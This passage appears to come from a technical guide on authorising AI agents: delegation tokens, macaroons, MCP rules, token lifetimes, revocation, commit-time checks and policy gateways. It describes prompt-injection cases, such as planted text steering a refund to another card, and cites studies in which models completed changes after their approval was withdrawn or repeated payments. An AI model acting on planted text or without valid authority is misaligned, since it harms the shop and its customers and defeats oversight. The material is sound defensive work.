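South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a fuller record made of three linked tokens. The first is the identity token a person already receives when logging in through OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The second describes the agent, including its capabilities and known limits. The third, a delegation token, connects the other two and states what the agent may do for that person and for how long. A service can then check the person, the agent and the grant separately, although someone trustworthy still has to vouch for the description of the agent.

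They also suggested translating a person's plain-language limits into formal access rules that the person can inspect. If a language model does the translating, it may make the same mistakes described earlier in model-written policies. The paper is a design proposal, so it offers no evidence of how often this would happen.

### Each hop's authority is a subset of the last

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time one party passes it to another. Let P₀ be the set of actions on particular objects that Tom's token permits, and let Pᵢ be the set after i handovers. Attenuation requires

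Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ for every i, so that Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

No agent in the chain can then receive more authority than Tom passed on, or than any earlier agent received. Each token should likewise expire no later than the one it came from. The Coalition for Secure AI requires that authority never expand, but only recommends that it shrink at each hop. The formula also allows equal sets, so ten agents in a chain could each hold everything Tom granted and still comply with it.

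A careless token request can give an agent more rights than it needs. Under RFC 8693, requesting several permissions at several services means requesting every permission at every service. If the invoice agent requests "read" and "write" at the document server and the payment server, it is requesting four rights, including the right to change invoices. It needs only two, to read invoices and to write payment proposals. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

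Attenuation limits what an agent can do only if the agent has little authority outside the delegation chain. If the supplier checker has permanent access to the whole supplier database, it can ignore the narrow token and use that access instead, which makes it a confused deputy. The coalition therefore wants companies to keep an agent's own permissions separate from those it receives from a user.

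An agent may also receive authority from several delegation chains, which risks giving it broad access even when each delegation is narrow. In the OpenID Foundation's example, one agent can read email and another can reach financial systems. A third agent can act for both, so it has access to email and financial systems.

Sometimes it isn't clear whose authority the chain should start with. The OpenID Foundation's example is an agent in a Slack channel with twelve members who have different permissions. If the agent can do only what all twelve are allowed to do, one new employee could make it almost useless. If it can do anything that any member is allowed to do, the new employee can use a director's access by asking the agent. OAuth is designed for one person granting access to one program, so it has no standard way to express either choice. Using the permissions of whoever made the request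 seems better than both, but the other eleven members still see the agent's answer, which may contain information that some of them aren't allowed to see.

### Narrowing by a central issuer

With token exchange, the authorisation server issues a new token at every hop. This lets the company enforce a rule such as "the supplier checker never gets more than one record per token", even if the invoice agent asks for the whole database. The server can also log each handover and apply policy changes made since Tom signed in.

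RFC 8693 defines how to ask for a narrower token but leaves the decision to the server's policy, so a badly configured server could issue a broader token than it received. Extending the old token does not change the new one's expiry time, and withdrawing the old token does not necessarily withdraw the new one.

Each handover of authority needs a call to the server that issues tokens. A company with thousands of short-lived sub-agents would make many of these calls, and an outage would stop all new handovers. An attacker who took over the server could issue tokens for anyone.

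Transaction Tokens, which the IETF's OAuth group is developing, reduce the number of exchanges. When a request enters the company's systems, a central service issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the user and records details of the request, such as the invoice number. The internal services pass this token along unchanged. The supplier database can compare the request it receives with the original details, so an attacker who controls a service in the middle can't replace invoice 7302 with another.

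A Transaction Token stays the same at every hop, so the authority it carries doesn't narrow. Services throughout the company accept it, so a malicious service could try to reuse it elsewhere until it expires. Each service therefore also has to authenticate the program that sent the token and check what that program may do. Transaction Tokens work only inside one organisation or a group of systems under common control. They seem better suited to preserving the purpose of a request than to limiting what a sub-agent can do. The OpenID Foundation noted in March 2026 that few companies had implemented them.

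### Narrowing by the holder

A macaroon is a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues described the design in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature that depends on both.

The signature uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can calculate the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. Suppose the supplier database has a secret key K and creates a macaroon for the invoice agent. Its first signature is s₀, and each caveat then produces a new one:

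```
s₀ = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 5150")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action = read")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "supplier = 88")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time is before 10:07")
```

The invoice agent adds the three caveats itself. It then sends the supplier checker the identifier, the caveats and s₃, but not the earlier signatures. The supplier checker can add another restriction, such as "field = bank account", by using s₃ as the key for s₄. It cannot remove the time limit, because it would need s₂, which it never received and cannot calculate from s₃.

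When the macaroon arrives, the database repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the signature. It then checks that every caveat is true. Adding the caveat "supplier = 90" would not give access to a second supplier, because no request can be for both supplier 88 and supplier 90.

With macaroons, the invoice agent can start a hundred sub-agents and give each a different narrow token without calling a server. But nothing forces it to narrow the authority it passes on. If planted text misleads it, or its developer forgot to add caveats, it can hand over the original macaroon with all its authority. A central issuer can enforce a limit when the agent delegates, while the designer of a macaroon system has to add the most important caveats before the agent receives the token.

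The basic macaroon construction records which restrictions apply but not who added them, and the issuer may not know how many narrowed copies exist. A service also needs the secret key to check a macaroon's signature, and that key would let it create new macaroons. This is acceptable when the database checks its own tokens, but the shop couldn't safely give the key to another company. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this problem by using public keys.

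For most companies, a central issuer seems the safer way to pass authority from a person to an agent, because the company can enforce limits and keep a log. Letting the holder pass on a narrower version of its authority is more attractive for many brief sub-tasks inside one system.

### Why MCP forbids passing a token through

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has authorisation rules for the link between an agent's software and a tool server. *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July, makes these rules optional and applies them to servers that agents reach over the web. A tool server running on the agent's own computer should instead get its credentials from its local environment.

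The rules bind each token to one server. The agent's software must send the tool server's address in a `resource` parameter, both when it requests authorisation and when it requests the token. The authorisation server can then put that address in the token's audience field. The tool server must reject any token that wasn't meant for it, so a malicious weather tool can't reuse its token at the payment server.

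This depends partly on the authorisation server. The agent's software must send the parameter even if the authorisation server ignores it, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the parameter helps only when that server supports it. Without that support, the tool server needs another way to verify that the token is meant for it.

Many tool servers get their data from elsewhere. Suppose the shop's supplier tool fetches records from an accounting company's API. MCP forbids the tool server from forwarding the agent's token to the API, even though that would be the easiest method. The server must instead get a separate token from the authorisation server that the API trusts.

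The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that an API may treat a forwarded token as if it came from the tool server, or as if the tool server had already checked it. If neither the API nor the tool server checks the token properly, a token from an unrelated service could give access to the accounts. If the API accepts the agent's token, the agent could also bypass the tool server and any limits it applies.

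MCP is weaker at keeping permissions narrow over time. When an agent needs a new permission, the specification recommends that its software request a token that covers the new permission and all the earlier ones. This saves the user from approving the same access twice, but an agent that reads supplier records in the morning and proposes payments in the afternoon ends the day with a token for both. This matches the *CreepScope* example in which the agent gains each permission when it first needs it and never loses any.

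### Testing delegation with a hijacked model

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked whether existing systems would limit an agent if an attacker fully controlled its model. They derived eight requirements from four attacks: a confused deputy, reuse of a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with more access than its task needs.

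They then compared the requirements with MCP and three popular toolkits for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen. They read the specifications for MCP and nine standards or designs, and judged what each provides. The table gives their main findings.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Token exchange | Macaroons | SPIFFE |
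|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Authority only narrows at each hop | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Token tied to one program | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Short lifetimes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt withdrawal of access | No | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly |
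| Complete log that shows tampering | No | Unclear | Partly | No | No |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The entries for the three toolkits describe their default settings. Developers can add controls, and none of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system. Dantuluri and Sundi report that Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph in a separate audit, which makes that result more convincing.

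The other columns are matters of judgement. MCP is "unclear" on three requirements because the paper rates it differently in two places. The "yes" for macaroons on traceability seems generous, since the basic design doesn't record who added each caveat. None of the nine standards and designs fully provides prompt withdrawal or a complete log, and only SPIFFE replaces keys automatically. A company therefore has to combine several of them, and the paper found no standard way to do so for agents that delegate to other agents.

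Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools, to show how the parts could fit together. At each handover, it issues a new short-lived token that is narrower than the last and tied to the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call without consulting a model. They compared it with a simple system in which agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to allow.

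All four attacks succeeded against the simple system, but the broker blocked them. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with the shared token but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

Much of this follows from the test's design. A token that permits everything reaches all 8,100 actions, and a token for a task with one or two actions reaches one or two. Random tokens have almost no chance of matching an HMAC signature, so rejecting them mainly shows that the program has no obvious bug. The confused deputy test covers only misuse outside the delegated authority, and Carl's false complaint would still pass. The time per check excludes the network calls that a broker on another machine would need.

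The tests included no live model, and the researchers haven't connected the broker to any of the toolkits or released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The study makes a good case that common toolkits leave delegation to the developer. It gives much weaker evidence of how well a broker would work in a real company, where somebody has to describe thousands of tool calls precisely enough to narrow them.

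In one test of the broker, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a token stolen from that victim, as the researchers expected. Delegation is therefore only as secure as the method each agent uses to prove its identity.

### Access to another company's service

Token exchange is simplest when one authorisation server issues all the tokens. Suppose the shop keeps its invoices with an outside accounting service, which has its own authorisation server. The invoice agent could send Tom to the service's approval page, but he would have to give approval separately for each service, and the shop's administrators might not know what he had approved.

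The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, an IETF draft, uses the company login that both sides already trust:

1. Tom signs in to the invoice agent through the shop's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The agent receives an identity token for him.
2. The agent sends this token to the identity provider in a token exchange and names the accounting service's authorisation server as the audience.
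3. The identity provider checks whether the shop allows this agent to use the accounting service for Tom. If so, it returns a short-lived signed grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to the accounting service's authorisation server.
5. That server verifies the signature, finds Tom's account and issues its own access token for the accounting service.

The agent doesn't need a permanent key for the accounting service, and the shop can block the connection centrally. The accounting service still decides what the final token permits. Since Tom may never see an approval page, a policy that is too broad could give agents access to many employees' accounts without those employees noticing.

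The method works only if the accounting service already accepts logins from the shop's identity provider. Business software that a company buys for its staff commonly does, but Harlow Paper has no reason to accept the shop's logins. If Harlow's agent contacts the shop about an unpaid bill, the shop needs another way to decide whether to trust the agent.

### Long chains and outside agents

The subset rule limits what each agent receives but not how many agents receive it, and any of them might read planted text or leak a token. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that a company set a maximum depth of delegation according to how much risk it accepts, and enforce it through short lifetimes, restricted audiences and limits on token exchange. The company would need a separate limit on how many sub-agents each agent can start. If every agent can start five, a limit of three handovers after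 the first agent still allows 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents.

Enforcing the depth limit is harder for a service. The simplest way would be to count the nested actors, but RFC 8693 does not let a service use earlier actors in access decisions. The authorisation server could instead refuse another exchange once the chain reaches the limit. For high-risk actions such as payments, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends asking the person for approval, however short the chain is.

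A company can't count handovers that happen inside another company. If the shop gives Harlow's agent a token to read the status of invoice 7302, that agent may share the answer, and perhaps the token, with agents the shop knows nothing about. The coalition's minimum rule is to limit the scope and lifetime of whatever the company hands over. A token that can only read one invoice's status for five minutes is fairly safe even if several unknown agents use it.

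The coalition describes two approaches for outside agents. The shop can register known agents and their keys in advance, which gives strong assurance but takes work for each partner. Or it can check signed, short-lived credentials with each request, which suits unfamiliar agents. The coalition recommends that unknown agents start with restricted access, such as read-only permission.

The signature on such a credential is useful only if the shop trusts whoever issued it. The OpenID Foundation recommends federation, in which organisations agree on a few trusted authorities that vouch for others. An industry association might sign a statement listing Harlow's public keys and the kinds of credentials Harlow may issue. The shop could then check Harlow's agent without a separate agreement with Harlow. The foundation publishes a standard for this, OpenID Federation, so it has an interest in the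 recommendation. It acknowledges that federation doesn't address prompt injection or replace the checks on each request, so the shop would still have to decide which invoices Harlow's agent may see.

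## How long should access last, and how is it withdrawn?

The supplier checker reports that the account number on invoice 7302 matches Harlow Paper's record, so the shop can pay the £1,240. The invoice agent may propose payments but not make them, so it needs just-in-time access, a permission that exists only for this payment.

### The life of a just-in-time permission

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for any payment above £1,000. The names and times are again invented.

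| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 10:06 | The agent asks the authorisation server for permission to pay Harlow £1,240 for invoice 7302 |
| Check | 10:06 to 10:09 | The server verifies the agent's identity, confirms that Tom's task is still open and asks Priya, a manager, who approves |
| Issue | 10:09 | The server records the approval and issues a token for this payment, which only the payment system accepts |
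| Use | 10:11 | The agent submits the payment |
| Expiry | 10:19 | The token stops working and the server closes the approval |

If the server let the token expire but left the approval open, the agent could return at 10:20 and get another token for the same payment.

The ten-minute lifetime is a guess about how long the job will take. The agent needed only two minutes, so the token stayed valid for eight minutes after its use. The agent's software can revoke the token early by sending the server a message that it has finished. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, published in 2013, defines this message, partly to prevent abuse of abandoned tokens. If the guess is too short, the token expires before the agent finishes, and it has to request another.

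### How much does a shorter lifetime help?

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half that lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a key replaced every 90 days, and five minutes for a ten-minute token.

Now suppose the company revokes the credential after a delay, D, that is shorter than T. If the theft happens in the last D of the credential's life, which has a probability of D/T, the credential expires first, after D/2 on average. Otherwise, the thief has the full delay. The mean is therefore:

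(D/T) × (D/2) + (1 − D/T) × D = D − D²/(2T)

For T = 60 minutes and D = 15 minutes, this gives about 13 minutes, compared with 30 minutes without revocation. The table assumes a thief makes two calls a second.

| Lifetime | Revocation | Mean time the thief has | Calls in that time | New tokens per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 45 days | 7.8 million | Almost none |
| 90 days | After 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,800 | Almost none |
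| 60 minutes | None | 30 minutes | 3,600 | 24 |
| 60 minutes | After 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1,575 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | None | 5 minutes | 600 | 144 |
| 10 minutes | After 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 600 | 144 |

A short lifetime helps most when a company is slow to notice theft. If the company always reacted within 15 minutes, even a 90-day key would give a thief little time, but companies often take months. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, advises organisations without real-time revocation to choose lifetimes carefully. Revoking a ten-minute token after 15 minutes has no effect because the token has already expired.

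How long a thief can use a stolen token depends on how it was stolen. A ten-minute token found in yesterday's log has expired, but an attacker who intercepts one as the server issues it can use it for the full ten minutes. An intruder inside the agent's process has access for longer, because the process receives each new token until somebody notices the intrusion. Even five minutes allows 600 calls, which could be enough to copy a customer list.

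Issuing tokens puts a modest load on the server at first. A thousand agents with ten-minute tokens need 144,000 a day, or 100 a minute. One-minute tokens would multiply this by ten and reduce the average time a thief can use a stolen token by only four and a half minutes. The agents would also depend more on the server, since an outage of more than a minute would stop all of them.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST guide for US federal agencies, recommends a maximum lifetime of one hour for access tokens, less for riskier resources, and single-use or very short-lived tokens for high-risk applications. The IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), an early draft of the Transaction Tokens standard, gives five minutes as an example lifetime. For most agents, a token lifetime of ten minutes seems a sensible starting point, with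 single-use tokens for actions such as payments.

All these limits depend on the keys that sign the tokens. A thief with a signing key can create tokens with any expiry date. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend replacing a signing key after 30 days if a cloud provider uses it for several customers, after three months if it serves one customer, and after a year if an agency runs the system itself. By the same arithmetic, a thief who stole a 30-day key could still use it for 15 days on average.

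### How refresh tokens restore standing privilege

A refresh token lets an agent get new access tokens without asking the person to approve access again. The agent sends it to the authorisation server whenever an access token is about to expire.

Suppose Tom gives an agent a one-hour task. The agent's access tokens last ten minutes, but its refresh token lasts 30 days. The agent, or a thief who has copied the refresh token, can obtain 4,320 access tokens in a row and so keep access for the whole 30 days. An auditor who looked only at access tokens would miss this, because none lasts more than ten minutes. If every refresh also starts a new 30-day period, access continues for as long as someone uses the refresh token at least once every 30 days.

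Galluzzo and Regenscheid allow refresh tokens to outlast access tokens. For people, they recommend that refresh tokens last no longer than the interval at which a person must log in again. Programs have no such natural limit, and the draft sets no maximum lifetime for their refresh tokens. It recommends detecting compromised tokens and registering devices, and using revocation and proof of possession where possible.

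A company can set an overall time limit itself by making the refresh token expire at the task's deadline and not letting renewals extend it. Tom's agent would then get only six access tokens. The draft also lets organisations skip refresh tokens for sensitive work and require the user or program to authenticate again instead.

Refresh tokens do improve security because, as with workload credentials, each renewal lets the server recheck conditions such as whether Tom's task is still open. The server can do this without making every access token revocable. A server that renews tokens without checking loses this benefit.

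*Token revocation*, a practitioner's guide, recommends replacing the refresh token at every use. The server cancels the old token, and if anyone presents it again, the server treats this as a sign of theft and revokes the whole chain of tokens. The server can't tell whether the thief or the agent presented the old token, so both lose access. Even without a theft, an agent might lock itself out if it never received the reply to its last refresh and tried again with the old token.

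### Withdrawing access before it expires

At 10:10, Tom discovers that Harlow sent the wrong goods, and Priya withdraws her approval. The agent's payment token doesn't expire until 10:19. If the payment system checks only the signature and expiry time, it will still accept the token, because nothing in the token has changed.

Services can check signed tokens without contacting the issuer, which is convenient but makes the tokens hard to withdraw. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that companies can't always revoke such tokens immediately everywhere.

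One solution is introspection, which Richer (2015) defines in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*. The payment system sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies whether it is active. "Active" generally means that this server issued the token, it has not expired and nobody has revoked it. The payment system must also prove that it is allowed to ask, so that an attacker can't use the server to test guessed tokens.

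If 1,000 agents each make two calls a second, the authorisation server has to answer 2,000 such questions a second. Richer allows services to store and reuse answers, which makes the information less current. Storing each answer for a minute could reduce the load to about 17 questions a second, but an agent could then make up to 120 calls after losing its access. If the authorisation server goes down, the payment system has to either refuse all payments or accept tokens it can't check.

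With shared security signals, the issuer instead notifies services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three specifications for this in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems deliver the messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and the third specification covers changes to an account's security. If the shop disabled Tom's account, its identity provider could notify the outside accounting service, and that service could then end his sessions and his agents' sessions.

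A service that misses the message keeps accepting the token, so the company still needs short token lifetimes. Work to make different products compatible is also unfinished. The responsible working group decided on 15 September 2026 to revise its compatibility profile and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

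Revocation is harder when one login has produced many tokens. Under a draft of the IETF's revocation standard edited by Lodderstedt, each authorisation server's policy determines whether revoking one token also revokes related tokens and the approval behind them. The draft also warns that notice of a revocation may reach some servers later than others. To revoke a whole chain, the server needs a record of which token came from which.

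In the earlier chain, the supplier checker's token expires at 10:07 and the database's at 10:04. If the shop withdraws Tom's authority at 10:03, the authorisation server can immediately refuse further exchanges. Existing tokens may work for a few more minutes, but they will expire even if no revocation message reaches the services. With macaroons, the database can refuse the original macaroon's identifier, and every narrowed copy then fails.

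| Method | Delay before access ends | What happens in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Up to the remaining lifetime | Access still ends on time |
| Introspection for every request | Almost none | The service refuses everyone or accepts unchecked tokens |
| Introspection with stored answers | Up to the time the service keeps an answer | Stored answers work until they run out |
| Shared signals | The time to deliver and process a message | The service keeps accepting the token |
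| Cascading revocation | The delay at the slowest service in the chain | Services that miss the message accept tokens until they expire |

Introspection on every request is worthwhile for payments, which are relatively rare and hard to reverse. For reading an order's status, expiry alone is probably enough.

Two IETF drafts could make withdrawal faster. *Token Status List* lets services look up the current status of tokens in a published list. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request to revoke all of a user's tokens. In an emergency, a company can also stop publishing the public key that services use to verify tokens. This invalidates every token signed with the matching private key, including those of honest agents, although services that have stored the public key may accept them for a while longer.

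### When an approval changes before the agent acts

Revoking a token won't stop a payment if Priya withdraws her approval after the payment system checks the token but before it records the payment. Agents often lengthen the gap between the check and the payment, because they read an approval, plan several steps and act on it minutes later.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation, which means checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes a change permanent. For the Harlow payment, the payment system would have to confirm that:

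- a current approval covers this exact payment
- the facts behind the approval, such as Harlow's bank account, have not changed
- any earlier steps that the payment depends on are complete
- the request matches the approved recipient and amount
- nobody has cancelled the work that produced the request

All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose Priya approves the payment while Harlow's supplier record is at version 7. Harlow then changes its bank account, creating version 8. Another manager, Omar, approves the payment to the new account but then withdraws his approval. A system that checked each condition separately would find an approval that has not been withdrawn (Priya's) and an approval based on version 8 (Omar's), and would pay, even though nobody still approves paying the new account. If Omar had not withdrawn his approval, it would be enough, even though Priya's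 is based on version 7.

If a separate service manages the approvals, it can issue a short-lived reservation that permits one exact payment, once. The payment system uses up the reservation in the same step as it records the payment. A reservation can still be used after the approval is withdrawn, until it expires, so the gap becomes much shorter but does not disappear.

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all of which the vendors have since fixed. In five, an approval still applied after something had changed, such as when someone rewrote an approved script before the agent ran it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the 17 concerned OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't indicate how common the problem is among other agents.

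Santos-Grueiro then tested whether five models would notice on their own when they lost the authority to act. The models worked on 18 simulated tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often the models completed the task without valid authority when the service did not enforce the rule.

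| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests. A notice helped every model, but a status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while most of the others checked much less often.

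A better model can't always prevent outdated actions. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then carry out the approved action without checking again. In tests where the facts changed during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 outdated changes, and the model had no chance to intervene. In matching runs with commit-time checks, which happen just before a change is made, the system refused all 28.

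The checks did not necessarily stop useful work. In coding tasks on OpenHands, another agent platform, the three strongest models published code to a live system in all 12 runs where the service ignored a withdrawn approval. With the check in place, the service refused every such attempt. In 11 of the 12 protected runs where the agent received no warning, the agent then published to a test system instead, which its instructions allowed and for which it had separate approval.

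Santos-Grueiro also found that a reservation can be too short. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none could use a reservation within 100 milliseconds, because the client took about 342 milliseconds to send it. When each worker had its own client program and they were changing different records, about 95% succeeded.

The complete process took 47–57 milliseconds in the main timing tests, which is a small delay for most agent tasks. No unauthorised changes occurred with protection, but this is partly a result of the test's design, because the service and the evaluator applied the same rule. A real company would have to list every fact an approval depends on and make sure no change could bypass the check.

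### One approval, two payments

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can pay Harlow twice even when each token works only once. The first payment succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent assumes the payment failed and asks for another token. If the issuer records only which tokens have been used, it creates a new one from the same approval, and the shop pays again.

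The researchers tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain results. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous reply and 24% after a handover or restart. Nobody was attacking the agents, and trying again is often reasonable when it is unclear whether the first attempt worked.

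The issuer of ordinary single-use tokens created a new token for every repeated request. Progent, which limits agents with permission rules, also let the tested repetitions through because its rules still allowed the action.

Their solution, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the approval. The record identifies the exact action, the person's confirmation and how many times the agent may perform it. If the agent asks again, CapLease returns the existing record instead of creating a new permission. Each permitted use goes through three states:

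1. Issued: the agent may start the payment.
2. Prepared: CapLease has reserved this use and given the payment a fixed reference number.
3. Committed: the payment system has confirmed a payment with that number.

If the system crashes in the prepared state, it tries again with the same reference number. The payment system has to recognise the number and return the first result instead of paying again, a property called idempotency. With an idempotent payment system, CapLease prevented all duplicate payments in 12,000 tests that interrupted and restarted the process, but duplicates still occurred when the payment system lacked this property.

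Xu and colleagues also built a version that kept the same record on a server and gave the agent only a reference to it. This version prevented duplicates equally well, so the protection came from the record, not the token's design.

CapLease still has to recognise when two requests mean the same thing. In a separate test, it initially missed 13.9% of equivalent requests because the agent had worded them differently. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. CapLease also relies on correct tool descriptions. When the researchers labelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of the security test cases led to unsafe actions.

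CapLease and commit-time authorisation complement each other. Commit-time authorisation checks whether Priya's approval still stands when the payment happens, but it doesn't use up the approval unless the company's policy requires this. CapLease prevents a second use, but relies on another system to decide whether the payment was acceptable. Both need records that outlast the token. Least persistence applies to the agent's permission, and if the company also deleted the record of an approval when that permission ended, it could no longer tell that the agent had already used the approval.

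### What remains after access ends

When a credential expires, the agent loses access to a service but keeps whatever it has already copied or set up.

| What remains | Why it matters | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | The agent may repeat facts it can no longer look up, or follow planted instructions during a later task | Keep a separate memory for each task and delete it at the end |
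| Cached data | Search indexes and temporary files may still contain customer records | Give each copy an expiry date and a link to its source, so that the company can find and delete it |
| Scheduled jobs | A job the agent created may run every night with its own credential | Give every job an owner and an end date, and cancel it with the agent |
| Keys in logs and files | An agent or a thief may find a key that still works | Revoke the key first, then remove the copies |
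| Forgotten agents | An agent nobody uses may still be able to renew its access | End its registration unless an owner regularly confirms the need for it |

In a comment on NIST's post about agent identity, Atsign argues that revoking access must also cover data a service has already delivered, and claims its product can do this. Such a product can delete copies in software it controls, but not a copy an agent has emailed to someone.

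Galluzzo and Regenscheid require organisations to destroy every copy of a retired private signing key, including backups. They also suggest watching for attempts to use the key's old identifier, which could reveal a configuration error or an attack.

The order of steps matters when a company retires an agent. If it revokes the agent's current token first, the agent may simply get another. A safer sequence is:

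1. Remove the agent's registration and its right to renew credentials.
2. Revoke its refresh tokens, open approvals and current access tokens.
3. Stop the agent and any sub-agents it started.
4. Cancel its scheduled jobs, and disable any accounts or keys it created.
5. Delete its memory and cached data, except for records the company has to keep.
6. Retire its name permanently, so that a new agent can't inherit a permission somebody forgot to remove.

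### Expiry as a way to shut an agent down

The company may need to stop an agent on a machine it can't reach. If the agent's credentials all last ten minutes, the company can refuse to renew them, and within ten minutes the agent loses access to every service that checks them. This needs no cooperation from the agent. If the authorisation server fails, every agent loses access in the same way, so a company that uses expiry this way needs a reliable server.

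The agent can still do harm before its last token expires, and the model may keep running afterwards. The agent could also use a stolen key or a service that requires no credential. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that would run software only with proof that it meets a safety specification. If such hardware also required a certificate that expired, refusing to renew the certificate could stop the model as well as its access to other services.

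## Who checks each request, and who holds the secrets?

A permission that expires after ten minutes limits an agent only if some component checks the time whenever the agent makes a request. The model can't do this itself, because text planted by an attacker that persuades the model to send money can also persuade it that it has permission.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but they can only make attacks on a model less likely or less harmful. He recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules. He also advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain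 direct use of every tool the model can call.

He repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. Once the shop's agent had read Carl's complaint, it could request a refund, as Carl can, but not issue one. This would stop the shop from automatically paying a refund on his false complaint, but somebody other than the agent would have to decide every refund.

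### One refund, four components

The usual design has four components. The model proposes an action, and a policy enforcement point intercepts it. A policy decision point checks whether the company's rules allow the action. If they do, a broker attaches the credential the receiving service requires. Many companies combine the enforcement point and the broker in a gateway, a server that carries requests from agents to tools.

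Suppose Maya asks the refund agent to refund order 4471:

1. The model returns text proposing the tool "issue refund", with order 4471, £38 and the card ending 9021 as arguments.
2. The agent software sends this call to the gateway, along with a token that names Maya and the agent. The gateway checks the token and holds the call.
3. The gateway asks the decision point whether this agent, acting for Maya, may make this refund.
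4. The decision point looks up the order in the shop's records, finds that the amount and card match, and answers yes.
5. The broker takes the payment system's credential from a vault, an encrypted store for secrets, and attaches it to the request.
6. The payment system makes its own checks and issues the refund. The gateway records the result and returns it to the agent without the credential.

If planted text gets the model to propose a card ending 5567 instead, the decision point rejects the request because the order record lists a different card, so the broker never attaches a credential. The decision point doesn't use the model's reasons, so it rejects the request however thoroughly the text has misled the model.

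The agent software still needs its own credential to reach the gateway. The software keeps that credential out of the text the model receives, so the model can't repeat it.

### The AuthZEN interface

Steps 3 and 4 used to need custom code for each pair of products. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the question and the answer. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group produced this standard, which became final in January 2026. For Maya's refund, the gateway could send:

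```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "maya" },
  "action": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "properties": { "amount": "38.00", "currency": "GBP", "card_ending": "9021" }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "4471" },
  "context": { "agent": "refund-agent", "time": "2026-10-07T14:10:00+01:00" }
}
```

The simplest answer is:

```json
{ "decision": true }
```

If the answer is "false", the gateway must block the request. The answer can also include reasons, or a requirement that Maya log in again with a stronger method. The standard doesn't cover how the decision point reaches its answer, so a company can replace its policy software without rewriting its gateways.

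The context field is optional, but in this example it is the only field that identifies the agent. A policy based only on the subject would let the agent do everything Maya is allowed to do.

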